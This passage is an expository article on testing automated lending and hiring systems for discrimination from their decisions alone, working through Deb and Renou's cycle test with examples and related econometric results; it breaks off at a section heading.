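# Testing automated decision systems for discrimination from their outputs alone

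## What an outputs-only audit is and why unequal approval rates do not settle it

An outputs-only audit studies only a decision-maker's decisions to try to find out whether it discriminates. The decision-maker can be a bank, an employer, a judge or a computer model. For an AI system, "decision-maker" means one fixed version running on fixed instructions, since a new version may decide differently. The auditor is outside the organisation and has no access to its source code, training data or staff. The auditor has a list of cases, each a single application or file, and the yes or no each one received.

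US mortgage data are a real example of such a record. Lenders report their applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), and a federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), publishes each lender's loan-level file online. The CFPB's *2025 HMDA data on mortgage lending now available* announces the latest batch. The South Carolina Department of Consumer Affairs, which analyses these records for its state, says they include the loan amount, the action taken, the reason for denial, and the applicant's income, race, ethnicity and gender. An auditor can quickly calculate each group's approval rate from these fields. The file does not contain the lender's own estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying, or the minimum chance the lender required to approve a loan.

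The economics paper *Dynamic Choice and Common Learning* (Deb and Renou, 2021) describes a researcher in the same position, who sees a finite sequence of choices by several people but knows nothing about the preferences, starting beliefs or information behind them.

In social science, "audit" refers more narrowly to an experiment. In a correspondence audit, for example, researchers send employers applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the applicant's name. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) notes that people now use the word for almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including studies that only observe what the algorithm does. An outputs-only audit is one of these observational studies.

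### The parts of a decision

The output is the decision. The state is the unknown fact the decision depends on, such as whether the applicant would repay. The decision-maker's belief is the probability it assigns to the favourable state after reading the file, and it approves the applicant when that probability is above its cutoff.

The cutoff depends on how the decision-maker weighs wrong approvals against wrong rejections. If a wrong approval causes a loss of *a* and a wrong rejection a loss of *r*, then at belief *p* the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *a* from approving and *p* × *r* from rejecting. The two are equal at the cutoff, *p* = *a* / (*a* + *r*). A lender that loses nine dollars on a bad loan for every dollar it earns on a good one should therefore lend only when *p* is above 90%.

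An automated decision-maker's objective is whatever its builders set it to maximise or minimise. Its training prior is what it learned from its training data and applies to each new case. The most important part of that prior for discrimination testing is the base rate, which is how probable the decision-maker assumes the favourable state to be for members of a group before it reads the individual case.

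| Term | In a credit model | In a language model that screens CVs |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Approve or decline | Invite or reject |
| Objective | Accurate prediction of default, sometimes weighted by profit | Prediction of text, later training on feedback, then the employer's instructions |
| Training prior | Patterns in past loans | Associations in the text it was trained on |
| State | Whether the applicant would repay | Whether the candidate would perform well |
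| Belief | The repayment probability behind the score | An implicit estimate, which the model may never put into a number |
| Cutoff | The score at which approval begins | How promising a candidate has to look, given the instructions and the training |
| Base rate | The repayment rate the model attributes to a group, directly or through a proxy such as postcode | The performance the model associates with a name or a school before the rest of the CV counts |

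The distinction between belief and cutoff fits a credit model closely and a language model loosely. Even in credit, the two can be hard to separate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) compares two ways of building a predictor. In the first, developers train the model to give well-calibrated probabilities, and the user then applies a preference about which mistakes are worse. In the second, developers build that preference into the training, so the score already reflects it before anyone sets a cutoff. The paper proves that the first design does at least as well across a wide class of decision problems, provided the user can apply the best rule to the probabilities without expense or effort. An outsider cannot tell from a list of declined applications which design a lender chose. A language model may have neither a belief nor a cutoff, and only decide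 as if it had both.

### Taste-based and statistical discrimination

Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, describes discrimination as differential treatment of ostensibly equal people based on their observable identities. One of economists' two traditional explanations for it is the taste-based account, which goes back to Gary Becker in 1957. In this account, an employer dislikes hiring from some group, even though its members are just as productive. In the terms above, this means applying a different cutoff to that group.

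Statistical discrimination needs no dislike. The decision-maker judges an individual partly by beliefs about the group, because the file alone leaves the state uncertain. Edmund Phelps gave the standard model in 1972. An employer sees a test score that measures productivity with some error, and estimates

productivity = *w* × (test score) + (1 − *w*) × (group average),

where *w* is the variance of productivity in the group divided by that variance plus the variance of the error. The noisier the test, the smaller *w* becomes and the more the group average counts. Groups can then fare differently for two reasons. Their averages may differ, or the test may be noisier for one of them.

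Suppose both groups average 50, and *w* is 0.8 for one and 0.5 for the other. A candidate who scores 70 gets an estimate of 66 in the first group and 60 in the second. At a score of 30 the order flips, with estimates of 34 and 40. The errors cancel across everyone, so if pay rises in a straight line with the estimate, both groups earn the same on average. Onuchic explains that the averages differ once the reward is not a straight line, and a yes-or-no decision is far from one. *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (2022) traces this form of discrimination precisely to how informative a group's observable traits are about skill, and argues that the link holds well beyond wages.

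Statistical discrimination is not innocent even when it relies on an accurate base rate, because the discrimination itself can produce that rate. Onuchic describes a line of models, begun by Kenneth Arrow, in which employers expect less of one group, so members of that group see little point in paying for training, and the low expectation comes true.

The law classifies discrimination differently. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) defines disparate treatment as intentional harm based on a trait such as race or sex, and disparate impact as disproportionate and unjustified harm from a seemingly neutral policy, whatever the intent.

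### One approval gap, three explanations

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B, and approves 60 from A and 40 from B. Each group has 40 applicants with strong files, 20 with middling files and 40 with weak files. The repayment rate would be 80% for strong files, 50% for middling files and 20% for weak files, so half of each group would repay. For group A, the lender estimates these rates correctly and sets its cutoff at a 40% chance of repayment, so it approves the strong and middling applicants. At least three different lenders would approve exactly 40 applicants from group B.

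The first lender sets a higher cutoff for group B. It holds the same beliefs about B as about A but requires a 60% chance of repayment from B, so it rejects B's middling applicants, who are at 50%. According to the cutoff formula, this lender behaves as though the harm of a bad loan, relative to that of losing a good one, were 2.25 times as great in B as in A.

The second keeps the cutoff at 40% but starts from a lower base rate, assuming that only one in three applicants from B repays. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the file. In this example, a strong file multiplies the odds of repayment by four, a middling file leaves them unchanged, and a weak file divides them by four. Starting from odds of 1 to 2, a strong file raises the estimated probability of repayment to 67%, while a middling file leaves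 it at 33%, below the cutoff. The assumption is false here, since half of group B would repay. If it were true, B would also have fewer strong files, and approvals would drop to 32.

A third lender uses the same cutoff and the same base rate for both groups, but B's files are less informative. Perhaps the records that separate middling from weak applicants are missing for B, so those 60 people look alike. Eighteen of the 60 would repay, so the lender estimates each one's chance of repaying at 30% and rejects them all.

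| | Cutoff | Base rate | Belief, strong file | Belief, middling file | Belief, weak file | Approved of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 60 |
| Group B, higher cutoff | 60% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 40 |
| Group B, lower base rate | 40% | 33% | 67% | 33% | 11% | 40 |
| Group B, less informative files | 40% | 50% | 80% | 30% | 30% | 40 |

The three lenders approve the same 40 people in group B and refuse the same 60, so their records are identical line by line. Only the first lender discriminates by taste, but even a longer record of the same kind would not distinguish it from the other two.

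An auditor also cannot correct for the quality of the files with a rule of thumb, because poor information does not always lower a group's approval rate. If B's files were blank, the lender would give everyone in the group a 50% chance of repaying, and with a cutoff of 40% it would approve all 100. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives an example in which a single cutoff of 50% produces lending rates of 50% and 38%, and the group with the lower rate is the one whose risk is *easier* to judge. The third explanation does not rule out discrimination, because a lender may have chosen not to look at useful information. The paper cites redlining, in which lenders ignored key indicators of individual creditworthiness to justify refusing loans to racial minorities.

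The usual remedy is to check whether approval rates still differ among applicants with similar incomes, debts and so on. Gaebler and Goel call this a benchmark test, and its known weakness is that the analyst may lack information the lender had. Garcia and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, ran a comparison of this type on more than 30 million US home-purchase applications from 2018 to 2024. After they adjusted for the applicants' finances and the lender, Black applicants were still 7.8 percentage points more likely than White applicants to be denied. Observable characteristics explained at most 41% of the gap. The large remainder is a good reason to investigate, but it does not identify a cause, since a stricter cutoff, a lower base rate or items missing from the public data could each produce it. Complete files would help with the missing items, but they would not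 distinguish between the first two lenders in the table, who both reject middling applicants from B while approving applicants from A with identical files.

### What choices reveal

Economists have long studied how to infer what a chooser wants from what it chooses, an approach they call revealed preference. Paul Samuelson began it in 1938, hoping to build a theory of consumer choice that did not rely on desires nobody can observe. If a person's choices are consistent enough, economists can use them to construct a complete ranking of the options, and the person behaves as if following it.

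The book chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* presents this result and argues that such a ranking is not the same as the person's preferences, because choices also depend on beliefs. Its example is Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison, although he could have eloped with her. Someone who inferred his preferences from that choice alone would conclude that he preferred death to eloping with Juliet, when he falsely believed she was dead. A lender that refuses a creditworthy applicant may also have a false belief about that applicant, so an auditor has to assume something about the lender's beliefs to infer its cutoff from its refusals.

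An outputs-only audit cannot rule anything out unless the auditor assumes some limit on the decision-makers' private information. Deb and Renou point out that if each decision-maker may have private information of any kind, every possible record of choices can be explained even when they all have the same preferences, because one can always invent a belief that would justify a given decision.

Deb and Renou's solution is to compare two decision-makers on the same cases. They assume common information, meaning that both hold the same belief about each case, and a stable cutoff, meaning that neither changes its standard from case to case. The auditor does not need to know what the shared belief is. Any disagreement must then come from their cutoffs, which rules out some patterns, such as a cycle, in which the two disagree in opposite directions on two cases. A reversal, in which one is stricter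 with men and the other with women, suggests that at least one has a different cutoff for one group. Deb and Renou had people in mind, such as employers reading the same CVs or judges hearing the same evidence.

The question here is whether the method also works on AI systems, and how far an auditor could trust the answer. This now matters in practice. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes language models as a fundamental component of corporate hiring, where they write job descriptions, screen candidates and answer applicants. Vendors commonly keep the objectives and training data of such systems private, so an outsider has only the outputs to test.

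Even if a vendor disclosed its system's objective, that might not reveal what the system favours. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty leading models from ten providers chose between tasks that they then had to carry out. The paper suggests that many of the resulting preferences are not easily explained by training objectives. Choices among job applicants may follow other patterns, but the finding gives an auditor some reason not to rely on a vendor's stated objective. An auditor also cannot assume that a new version of a model will behave like the last one. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models on CVs, with 24,024 paired postings for each model, and reports that the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations.

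## The cycle test for two decision-makers judging the same cases

Deb and Renou's test checks whether a simple model of shared beliefs and fixed cutoffs could have produced the decisions that two or more decision-makers made on the same cases. If the model could not have produced them, at least one of its assumptions is false. Repeating the check separately on each group's cases gives some indication of which assumption is false.

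### The model

Each case *t* is either favourable or unfavourable, and all the decision-makers assign the same probability *p*ₜ to it being favourable. Decision-maker *i* has a fixed cutoff *u*ᵢ, and says yes when *p*ₜ is above *u*ᵢ and no when it is below.

Deb and Renou derive the cutoff from payoffs and get the lender's formula, *a* / (*a* + *r*), where *a* is the loss from a wrong approval and *r* the loss from a wrong rejection. Neither loss may be negative, and at least one must be positive. The decision-makers therefore agree on which answer is right in each state and differ only in how they weigh the two mistakes.

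In the full model, decision-makers share the same beliefs because they all start with the same prior, see the same evidence before each decision, and update by Bayes' rule. What they learn from one case can affect their beliefs about the next. For example, an employer who has just read about two successful mid-career applicants from the same degree programme may expect more of a third, younger applicant from that programme. Decision-makers who learn this way must see the cases in the same order for their beliefs to match. The order doesn't matter if they treat the applicants as unrelated.

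The auditor sees none of these quantities. A record of decisions *fits* the model if some combination of cutoffs and beliefs would have led to exactly those decisions. Deb and Renou call such a record "rationalizable".

Their definition excludes indifference, so each belief must be strictly above or strictly below each cutoff. Without that condition, any record would pass the test, because one could set every belief and every cutoff to 50% and make everyone indifferent about every case.

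### Why a record fits exactly when it has no cycle

A cycle consists of two cases, *s* and *t*, and two decision-makers, *i* and *j*, who disagree in opposite directions:

| | Decision-maker *i* | Decision-maker *j* |
|---|---|---|
| Case *s* | yes | no |
| Case *t* | no | yes |

Deb and Renou prove in Theorem 1 that a record fits the model if and only if it contains no cycle.

For the first half, suppose that a record with this cycle did fit. Decision-maker *i* approved *s* and refused *t*, and decision-maker *j* did the opposite, so

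*p*ₛ > *u*ᵢ > *p*ₜ and *p*ₛ < *u*ⱼ < *p*ₜ.

The first line of inequalities implies that *s* is a more promising case than *t*, and the second implies the opposite. They cannot both be true, so a record with a cycle never fits.

This argument does not use the prior, the evidence or Bayes' rule. The decision-makers could have formed their beliefs with a regression, a rule of thumb or a guess, and the contradiction would remain as long as they arrived at the same number for each case. The two cases also don't need to be adjacent in the list.

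The second half starts from a record with no cycles and constructs cutoffs and beliefs that reproduce it. For any two decision-makers, one must have approved every case that the other approved. Otherwise, each would have approved some case that the other refused, and those two cases would form a cycle. So the auditor can rank all the decision-makers from strictest to most lenient. The ranking is consistent because if *j* approved everything that *k* did, and *i* approved everything that *j* did, then *i* approved everything that *k* did.

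Deb and Renou use a standard theorem to turn this ranking into cutoffs, but one can also write the cutoffs down directly. If there are *T* cases and decision-maker *i* approved *n*ᵢ of them, let

*u*ᵢ = 1 − (*n*ᵢ + 1) / (*T* + 2).

This number is always strictly between 0 and 1, and it falls as the number of approvals rises.

The auditor must now assign a belief to each case. Suppose *i* approved a case that *j* refused. Then *j* cannot have approved everything that *i* did, so *i* must have approved everything that *j* did, plus at least this case. Decision-maker *i* therefore has more approvals and a lower cutoff. So on any given case, everyone who said yes has a lower cutoff than everyone who said no, and the auditor can choose any belief between the two groups' cutoffs. If everyone said yes, the auditor can choose any belief above the highest cutoff, and if everyone said no, any belief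 below the lowest. These cutoffs and beliefs reproduce every decision in the record.

The last step is to show that Bayes' rule could have produced the beliefs. Deb and Renou start from a prior of 50% and let the state stay the same throughout. They then suppose that the evidence arriving before decision *t* is more likely in the favourable state than in the unfavourable one by a factor of

[*p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)] × [(1 − *p*ₜ₋₁) / *p*ₜ₋₁].

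A factor below 1 means that the evidence is unfavourable. Evidence of this strength moves a Bayesian from *p*ₜ₋₁ to exactly *p*ₜ, and such evidence is always possible. Any sequence of beliefs could therefore have come from correct updating, so the decisions cannot show whether the decision-makers update correctly. They also cannot show whether the state changes from case to case, since every record that fits a changing state also fits a constant one. The test therefore works for a language model that does not reason in probabilities. The two decision-makers only have to behave as if the same number summarised each file.

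The ranking also limits how the same decision-makers can decide later cases without creating a cycle. In Deb and Renou's example with three decision-makers, only the first approves case 1 and only the first two approve case 2, which fixes the order of all three cutoffs. Of the eight possible combinations of answers on a third case, only four avoid a cycle. With ten ranked decision-makers, only 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations do. Unanimous answers never create a cycle, so they never count against the model.

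### Two employers and six applicants

Deb and Renou illustrate the test with two employers who read the same six applications, three from men (m1 to m3) and three from women (f1 to f3). "Yes" means an invitation to interview.

| Applicant | Employer 1 | Employer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | yes | yes |
| m2 | yes | no |
| m3 | no | no |
| f1 | no | no |
| f2 | no | yes |
| f3 | yes | yes |

Approval rates are of little use here, since each employer invites three people and together they issue three invitations to men and three to women. But m2 and f2 form a cycle, because Employer 1 invites m2 and not f2, while Employer 2 invites f2 and not m2. If each employer has a single cutoff for everyone, no shared beliefs could explain all twelve decisions.

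The men's applications on their own contain no cycle. Employer 1 invites every man Employer 2 invites, plus m2, so its cutoff for men is lower. The formula above gives cutoffs of 40% for Employer 1 and 60% for Employer 2. Beliefs of 80%, 50% and 20% about m1, m2 and m3 then reproduce all six decisions.

The women's applications contain no cycle either, but the employers' order is reversed. Employer 2 invites every woman Employer 1 invites, plus f2. The formula now gives cutoffs of 60% for Employer 1 and 40% for Employer 2, and beliefs of 20%, 50% and 80% about f1, f2 and f3 reproduce the decisions. Other percentages would also fit, but every set of cutoffs that fits the men's data puts Employer 1's below Employer 2's, and every set that fits the women's data puts it above.

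If the two employers share their beliefs about each applicant, the order can reverse only if at least one of them has a different cutoff for women than for men. Deb and Renou regard the reversal as suggestive evidence of taste-based discrimination, but it does not identify the employer responsible. Employer 1 may demand more of women, Employer 2 may demand more of men, or both may be true. The condition about shared beliefs matters because employers who assumed different base rates for women could produce the same reversal.

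The men and women in the example do not need to have similar qualifications. In the cycle test, the auditor compares two decisions on one application, then two decisions on another, and never has to judge whether m2 is as good a candidate as f2. A correspondence audit, by contrast, requires pairs of applications that match in everything except the signal of group membership.

### Running the test

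With two decision-makers and yes-or-no answers, the whole test comes down to counting disagreements:

1. Collect the cases that both decision-makers have decided, and note the group each case belongs to. If either of them might learn from one case to the next, make sure that both received the cases in the same order.
2. Set aside every case on which they agree, since neither case in a cycle can be one of these.
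3. Within each group, count the cases that only the first decision-maker approved and the cases that only the second approved.
4. If both counts are above zero in a group, that group's cases contain a cycle.
5. If only one count is above zero, there is no cycle, and the decision-maker that refused the disputed cases is the stricter one for that group.
6. Compare the groups. If one decision-maker is stricter for the first group and the other is stricter for the second, there is a reversal.
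7. If there are more than two decision-makers, repeat steps 2 to 6 for every pair. A cycle never involves more than two.

In the six-applicant example, the counts are 1 and 0 for men and 0 and 1 for women, which is a reversal.

Deb and Renou call one of the two groups "favoured" and the other "disadvantaged". They interpret the possible results as follows.

| Favoured group | Disadvantaged group | All cases together | Inference |
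|---|---|---|---|
| No cycle | No cycle, and the same decision-maker is stricter | No cycle | No evidence of discrimination, but neither kind is ruled out |
| No cycle | No cycle, but the other decision-maker is stricter | Cycle | Evidence of taste-based discrimination by at least one decision-maker |
| No cycle | Cycle | Cycle | Suggestive evidence of statistical discrimination by at least one decision-maker |
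| Cycle | With or without a cycle | Cycle | None, because the model already fails for the favoured group |

The third row is Deb and Renou's test for statistical discrimination. The two decision-makers act as if they shared beliefs about the favoured group, but no shared beliefs and fixed cutoffs could explain the cycle in the disadvantaged group. Suppose one woman has long experience but a career break, and another has less experience but no break. An employer who treats a break as a bad sign in women might invite only the second, while an employer who ignores breaks might invite only the first. If both employers ignore breaks in men's applications, the cycle will appear only among women.

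Deb and Renou do not consider this conclusive. The two decision-makers' beliefs may differ because they started from different priors or because they interpreted the same evidence differently. The basic test cannot show which explanation is right or which decision-maker is discriminating. The beliefs may also be the same while the cutoff varies within the group. For example, an employer who holds older women to a stricter standard than younger women could create a cycle among the women's applications through taste alone.

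A result in the first row offers little reassurance, because the test detects only differences between decision-makers. Two employers who both raise their cutoffs for women will pass if the order of the cutoffs stays the same. Two employers who share a false belief about women will also pass.

Deb and Renou's formal condition for a difference in order allows the two cutoffs to be equal in one group, but equal cutoffs in one group are not enough for a reversal. If the employers agreed on every man and only Employer 1 rejected f2, all the disagreements would point the same way. The full record would contain no cycle, and one cutoff per employer would explain it.

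Deb and Renou think experiments suit the test better than ordinary records, in which the auditor rarely knows the order in which each decision-maker read the files. They suggest sending employers fictitious applications in rounds, and starting each new round only after the employers have decided on the previous one.

### Graded outputs and unusual preferences

Many screening systems have more than two outcomes, such as "reject", "hold" and "interview", or a set of grades. Deb and Renou's Theorem 2 covers any number of ordered levels. Each decision-maker now has a series of cutoffs, one between each level and the next, and assigns each case the level whose range includes its belief about that case. A cycle is a pair of cases, *s* and *t*, where one decision-maker gives *s* a higher level than *t* and the other gives *t* a higher level than *s*. As before, a record fits the model if and only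 if it contains no cycle.

A cycle is impossible under the model because it would require contradictory beliefs. If *i* gives *s* a higher level than *t*, the shared belief about *s* must be higher than the shared belief about *t*, but if *j* gives *t* the higher level, the reverse must be true.

The converse has a shorter argument than Deb and Renou's. The auditor numbers the levels from the bottom up, adds the levels that each case received from all the decision-makers, and assigns beliefs that rise with that total. If any decision-maker put case *s* above case *t*, the absence of cycles means that none put *t* above *s*, so *s* has the higher total. Each decision-maker's levels therefore never fall as the total rises, and the auditor can place that decision-maker's cutoffs at the points where its levels change.

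Auditors should keep the original levels where they can, because merging them may hide a cycle. Suppose System A puts one applicant in "interview" and another in "hold", while System B puts the first in "reject" and the second in "hold":

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| First applicant | interview | reject |
| Second applicant | hold | hold |

This is a cycle. It disappears if the auditor counts "hold" as a no, because System B then appears to reject both applicants, or as a yes, because System A then appears to accept both.

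Very fine scales cause the opposite problem. If both systems score applicants from 0 to 100, the model requires that they never rank two applicants in opposite orders. Two systems built separately would probably violate that requirement somewhere in a long list, even if neither took group into account.

The state can also be a matter of degree, such as job performance. Deb and Renou show that the test still works if each decision-maker says yes when the expected value of the state, instead of a probability, is above their own cutoff. If the decision depends on several possible states in a more complicated way, the relationship between choices and beliefs is no longer as simple.

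The model also assumes that every decision-maker prefers to say yes in the favourable state, but a lender that makes its money from late fees might prefer borrowers who will struggle to repay. Deb and Renou's Corollary 1 allows for such decision-makers. The auditor may swap yes and no throughout any decision-maker's record, and the data fit this broader model if some choice of swaps removes every cycle.

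With two decision-makers, the broader model fails exactly when all four combinations of answers occur: both say yes, both say no, and they disagree in each direction. Disagreements in both directions form a cycle. Swapping yes and no in one decision-maker's record removes that cycle by turning the disagreements into agreements, but it also turns agreements into disagreements. This creates a new cycle if the two had agreed on at least one yes and at least one no. Swapping both records leaves the original cycle in place. Deb and Renou's example has four cases, one for each combination. The table of six applicants also has all four, in m1, m2, f1 and f2, so allowing one of the employers to prefer unproductive staff would not explain their decisions.

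### Why a single system needs a comparator

A cycle requires two decision-makers, so the record of just one can never fail the test. The model fits any such record if the cutoff is 50% and the decision-maker's belief is 90% for every case it approved and 10% for every case it refused. Even a CV-screening system that invited every man and rejected every woman would pass, because under the model it could have the same cutoff for everyone and very different beliefs about men and women.

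An auditor who wants to test one AI system therefore needs a second decision-maker that has judged the same cases, such as another vendor's system or an earlier version of the same system. This comparator must also approve some cases and refuse others. Each side of a cycle includes one yes and one no, so the test cannot use a comparator that accepts everybody or an exact copy that never disagrees with the system being tested.

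Other economists have developed tests for the choices of a single decision-maker. In *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, Shmaya and Yariv (2016) show that when laboratory subjects make decisions as they receive information, any behaviour is consistent with correct updating unless the researcher restricts how subjects may understand the experiment. Deb and Renou describe the subjects' task as reporting which state is more likely, which amounts to a known cutoff of 50%. So knowing the cutoff is not always enough to make a single decision-maker's record testable.

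De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, obtain a test from one person's sequence of actions, but they assume that the analyst knows the payoff from every sequence in every state. In one of their examples, a firm can bet on either of two technologies. The right bet pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3. The firm can also wait before betting, which multiplies the payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. Waiting earns at most 5δ, while tossing a coin and betting immediately earns 4 on average, whichever technology is better. If δ is below 0.8, no information could justify waiting. If δ is 0.8 or more, the firm may have begun with no idea which technology was better and expected to find out by waiting.

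Their general result follows the same pattern. No information can justify a sequence of actions exactly when a single rule for deviating from it improves the payoff along that sequence in every state and never lowers it elsewhere. The rule cannot rely on future actions. In some settings, this test rules out no observed sequence. For example, good news followed by bad news would explain why a chief executive pays for the first stage of a project and then withdraws, even though never starting would have been better in every state. A large sample of executives facing this choice could still contradict the theory. With the payoffs in the example, withdrawing loses 1 and completing the project gains at most 2, so no more than two-thirds of executives could rationally end up withdrawing. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) extends the result to cases where past actions affect what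 the decision-maker learns, again with known payoffs.

*Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2025) uses only the frequency of each action. It takes the payoffs as known and works out which priors could explain those frequencies. Suppose a lender with a known cutoff of 40% approves 40% of a group. Its beliefs about the approved applicants must lie between 40% and 100%, and its beliefs about the rest between 0% and 40%. The average belief must equal the base rate the lender assumes, so that base rate must be between 0.4 × 40% = 16% and 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 40% = 64%. An auditor who knew the cutoff could rule out any base rate outside this range, but without the cutoff could rule out nothing, because Doval and colleagues point out that some payoffs and some prior would always make the decision-maker indifferent between all its actions.

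The auditor of a private AI system is usually in that last position. Deb and Renou's method does not require the auditor to know the objective, but it needs a second decision-maker whose beliefs are closely related to those of the first. The test loses most or all of its power if the two agree only on whether new evidence is good or bad news. If the auditor knew both cutoffs, a single case could refute the model. For example, if two lenders hold the same belief about an applicant, the one that requires a 90% chance of repayment should never approve the applicant when the one that requires 80% has refused.

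### The same condition in research on treatment effects

Economists knew the condition that rules out cycles long before Deb and Renou applied it to discrimination. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, wanted to measure the effect of a programme on the people who take part. In one of their examples, two officials screen applicants for a social programme and admit them at different rates. If the choice of official is unrelated to how applicants would fare, a researcher can compare the later outcomes of the two officials' applicants.

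The comparison can mislead if each official admits some people the other would refuse. The benefit to people only the first official admits may then cancel out the benefit to those only the second admits, so a helpful programme can appear to have no effect. Imbens and Angrist therefore require monotonicity, which means that the official with the higher admission rate must admit everyone the other would have admitted. For yes-or-no decisions, this is the same as having no cycles.

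In Imbens and Angrist's example, each applicant sees only one official, and they call the condition "fundamentally untestable". In Deb and Renou's setting, both decision-makers judge every case, so an auditor can check the condition directly. Imbens and Angrist also doubt that the condition would hold for their two officials if admission depended on several criteria. That doubt applies to hiring and lending too. Two employers who weigh grades and experience differently can produce a cycle even if neither considers group.

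Theorem 1 also closely resembles a result about treatment decisions that Vytlacil proved in *Independence, Monotonicity, and Latent Index Models* (2002). The result is that monotonicity holds exactly when one can describe every decision by comparing two numbers, one that depends only on the official and one that depends only on the applicant. In the cycle test, these numbers are the cutoff and the belief.

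Heckman and Pinto (2017), in *Unordered Monotonicity*, give a short proof of Vytlacil's result using tables of ones and zeros. They show that monotonicity rules out the two-by-two pattern that Deb and Renou call a cycle. If a table doesn't contain this pattern, its row and column totals determine every entry. The totals of the six-applicant table don't determine its entries. If m2 and f2 exchanged results, the table would change, but each employer would still invite three people and each applicant position would still have the same number of invitations.

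The two conditions are no longer equivalent when there are more than two levels. The natural extension of monotonicity to ordered levels requires that one decision-maker never gives a lower level than the other. Systems A and B in the earlier example satisfy it, since A gives the first applicant a higher level than B does and the two agree on the second. But they rank the two applicants in opposite orders, so their record contains a cycle and does not fit Deb and Renou's model. Vytlacil (2006), in *Ordered Discrete-Choice Selection Models and Local Average Treatment Effect Assumptions*, also found that with ordered levels, Imbens and Angrist's assumptions are no longer equivalent to a model with constant thresholds, but weaker. An auditor with graded outputs therefore has to check directly for opposite rankings, even when one system always grades at least as generously as the other.

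## Choosing systems to compare and checking that they share information

A tester could compare an AI system with another vendor's model, another version of its own model, the same model with different instructions, or a human. The choice matters because a cycle can be attributed to the decision-makers' cutoffs only if both hold the same belief about each case.

### The same file does not mean the same belief

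Two AI systems can interpret identical files differently because they learned from different training data. These data act as private information, which Deb and Renou's basic model excludes. Suppose one lender trained its model mostly on loans to salaried workers, and another mostly on loans to the self-employed. The second model may have learned to recognise reliable borrowers with irregular incomes, while the first treats any irregular income as a warning. Given one applicant of each kind, the first model might approve only the salaried applicant and the second only the self-employed one. These decisions would form a cycle even though neither model considered race or gender.

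Language models can differ in what information they find in the same file. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built 210 résumés for 14 jobs from résumés that met every requirement, by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones. They asked four models to mark which qualifications each résumé showed. The detection rate for missing requirements ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

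Two systems can also disagree because of writing style. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) found that models screening cover letters favour the output of some AI writers over others, whatever the candidate's qualifications. A preference that all the screening models share would not make them disagree. But they also favour their own output, so System A may rank its own letter above one by System B, while System B does the opposite. If women used one writing tool more often than men did, the two systems could produce a reversal without responding to gender.

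The clearest case is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses data on real hiring decisions from pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through online games. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The company stores measurements of how each applicant played and reuses them if that person applies for another position within 330 days. As a result, many models judge exactly the same input.

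At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a sample of applicants through its models, producing results for 939 applicants and 495 models. The applicant with the fewest recommendations was recommended by 52 models and rejected by the other 443. The analysis counts any score above 0.5 as a recommendation for every model, so disagreement between two models must come from their scores rather than their cutoffs. The models also estimate different things, because each assesses how closely an applicant resembles a particular employer's staff. An auditor should compare systems that screen for the same job.

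### A shared ranking is enough

The cycle test allows decision-makers to hold different probabilities for the same case. Suppose a number *q*ₜ summarises how promising case *t* is, and decision-maker *i*'s belief is *g*ᵢ(*q*ₜ), which rises with *q*ₜ. Then *i* approves the case when *g*ᵢ(*q*ₜ) is above the cutoff *u*ᵢ, which happens exactly when *q*ₜ is above some fixed number *c*ᵢ. This is the original model with *q*ₜ in place of the shared belief and *c*ᵢ in place of the cutoff. Decision-makers with stable cutoffs who rank the cases in the same order can therefore never produce a cycle.

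For example, suppose both of these systems approve applicants above a cutoff of 40%:

| | System A's belief | System B's belief |
|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 80% | 60% |
| Second applicant | 50% | 30% |
| Third applicant | 20% | 10% |

System A approves two applicants, and System B approves only one of them, even though the cutoffs are equal. There is no cycle, but B looks stricter. The auditor recovers the order of *c*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ, which depends on pessimism as well as on standards.

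If the systems agree on the ranking within each group, the auditor can rule out cycles within each group but can't yet attribute a reversal to cutoffs. Two systems that apply a 40% cutoff to everyone could rank the men identically and the women identically, yet produce a reversal because they use different base rates. To exclude that explanation, the auditor must also assume that each system converts *q* into a belief in the same way for both groups.

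Comparing rankings also avoids the problem that the same score can mean different things from different models. Roy and colleagues found the score, out of 100, that best separated each model's acceptances from its rejections: 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 60 therefore tends to mean acceptance by the first two models and rejection by the other two.

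Some differences in reasoning leave the ranking intact. Deb and Renou describe a formula for people who overreact or underreact to evidence. In terms of odds, it is

odds after = odds before × (strength of the evidence)^β,

where β is 1 for a correct Bayesian, above 1 for someone who overreacts and below 1 for someone who underreacts. From a base rate of 50%, evidence of strength 4 takes a correct Bayesian to 80% and someone with a β of 0.5 to 67%. If the two share a base rate and each has the same positive β for every case, they still rank all the cases alike. If β varies from case to case, they may not.

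### When two decision-makers agree only on the direction of the evidence

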